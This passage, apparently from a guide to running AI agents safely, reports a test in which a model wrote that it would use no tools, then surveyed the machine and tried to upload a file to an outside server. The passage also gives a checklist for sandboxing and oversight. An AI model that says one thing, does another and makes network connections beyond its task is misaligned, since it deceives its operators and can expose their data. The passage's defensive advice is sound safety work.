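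A model with access to a command line can also try to make network connections that nobody asked for. On 26 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported such an attempt by Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools, then listed what was on the machine and tried to upload a test file to Alibaba's cloud storage in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no internet connection. On an ordinary laptop it could have succeeded, according to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*.

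One explanation is that the model learned this behavior in training. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* suggests that if Alibaba's practice environments routinely stored files on the company's own servers, the model could have learned to save files there by default. The other is a deliberate mechanism for sending data to Alibaba. Cohere says it cannot tell which is right.

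Critics also objected to Cohere's follow-up test, which gave the model the start of a network command and let it fill in the address. That could prompt the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurs. Cohere replied that the original attempt happened without this prompting, and published its records. One researcher who examined them found no evidence of an intentional backdoor, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. Cohere sells competing models to governments and businesses, so it could gain from distrust of free Chinese ones.

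The behaviour seems more likely to be left over from training, because the file held only test text and training has also produced odd behaviour in other models. It was also rare, occurring in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. Someone who ran ten 20-step tasks a day would see fewer than one such attempt a year on average, while a service with ten million actions a week could see up to 100 a week.

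The incident is not evidence against Liquid AI's model. A firewall that blocks all outgoing connections except those the task needs would keep an agent from reaching an unapproved server, whether the cause is a bad habit or a backdoor. To find out which steps of a typical task need the network, a user can disconnect the laptop, run the task, and see which steps fail.

Data that stays on the laptop needs protection as well. An agent that has read tenants' letters may keep parts of them in its memory files and logs, where it can read them again during a later task. Anyone handling confidential documents should find out where the harness stores these files and delete them when the work is done.

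### A checklist

1. Give the agent only the files and tools the task requires. The housing briefing needs a search tool, a browser and one folder, but no access to email. Avoid plugins, and install skills only from a source you trust.

2. Run the agent in a separate user account or a container. Put copies of documents there instead of originals, leave out saved passwords, and restrict outgoing connections. If a tool needs a password, create one with narrow rights that you can cancel.

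3. Require approval before the agent sends, pays for, publishes or deletes anything. Look at the actual recipient, text and attachments, because the agent's summary of them may be wrong. Base the rule on the type of action. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an approval system that improved on OpenClaw's own defences but looked for suspicious patterns, and so missed some disguised commands.

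4. Check results without relying on the agent. Open the finished file, follow the links, recalculate a total and look in the "sent" folder. For a long task, do this after each stage.

5. Keep about ten of your own tasks and run each one three times before trusting the agent with similar work. Include one in which a tool returns damaged data and one in which a document contains a harmless stray instruction. Repeat the tests after any change to the model file, chat template or harness. Even 30 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%, so tasks with serious consequences still need a person to check each result.
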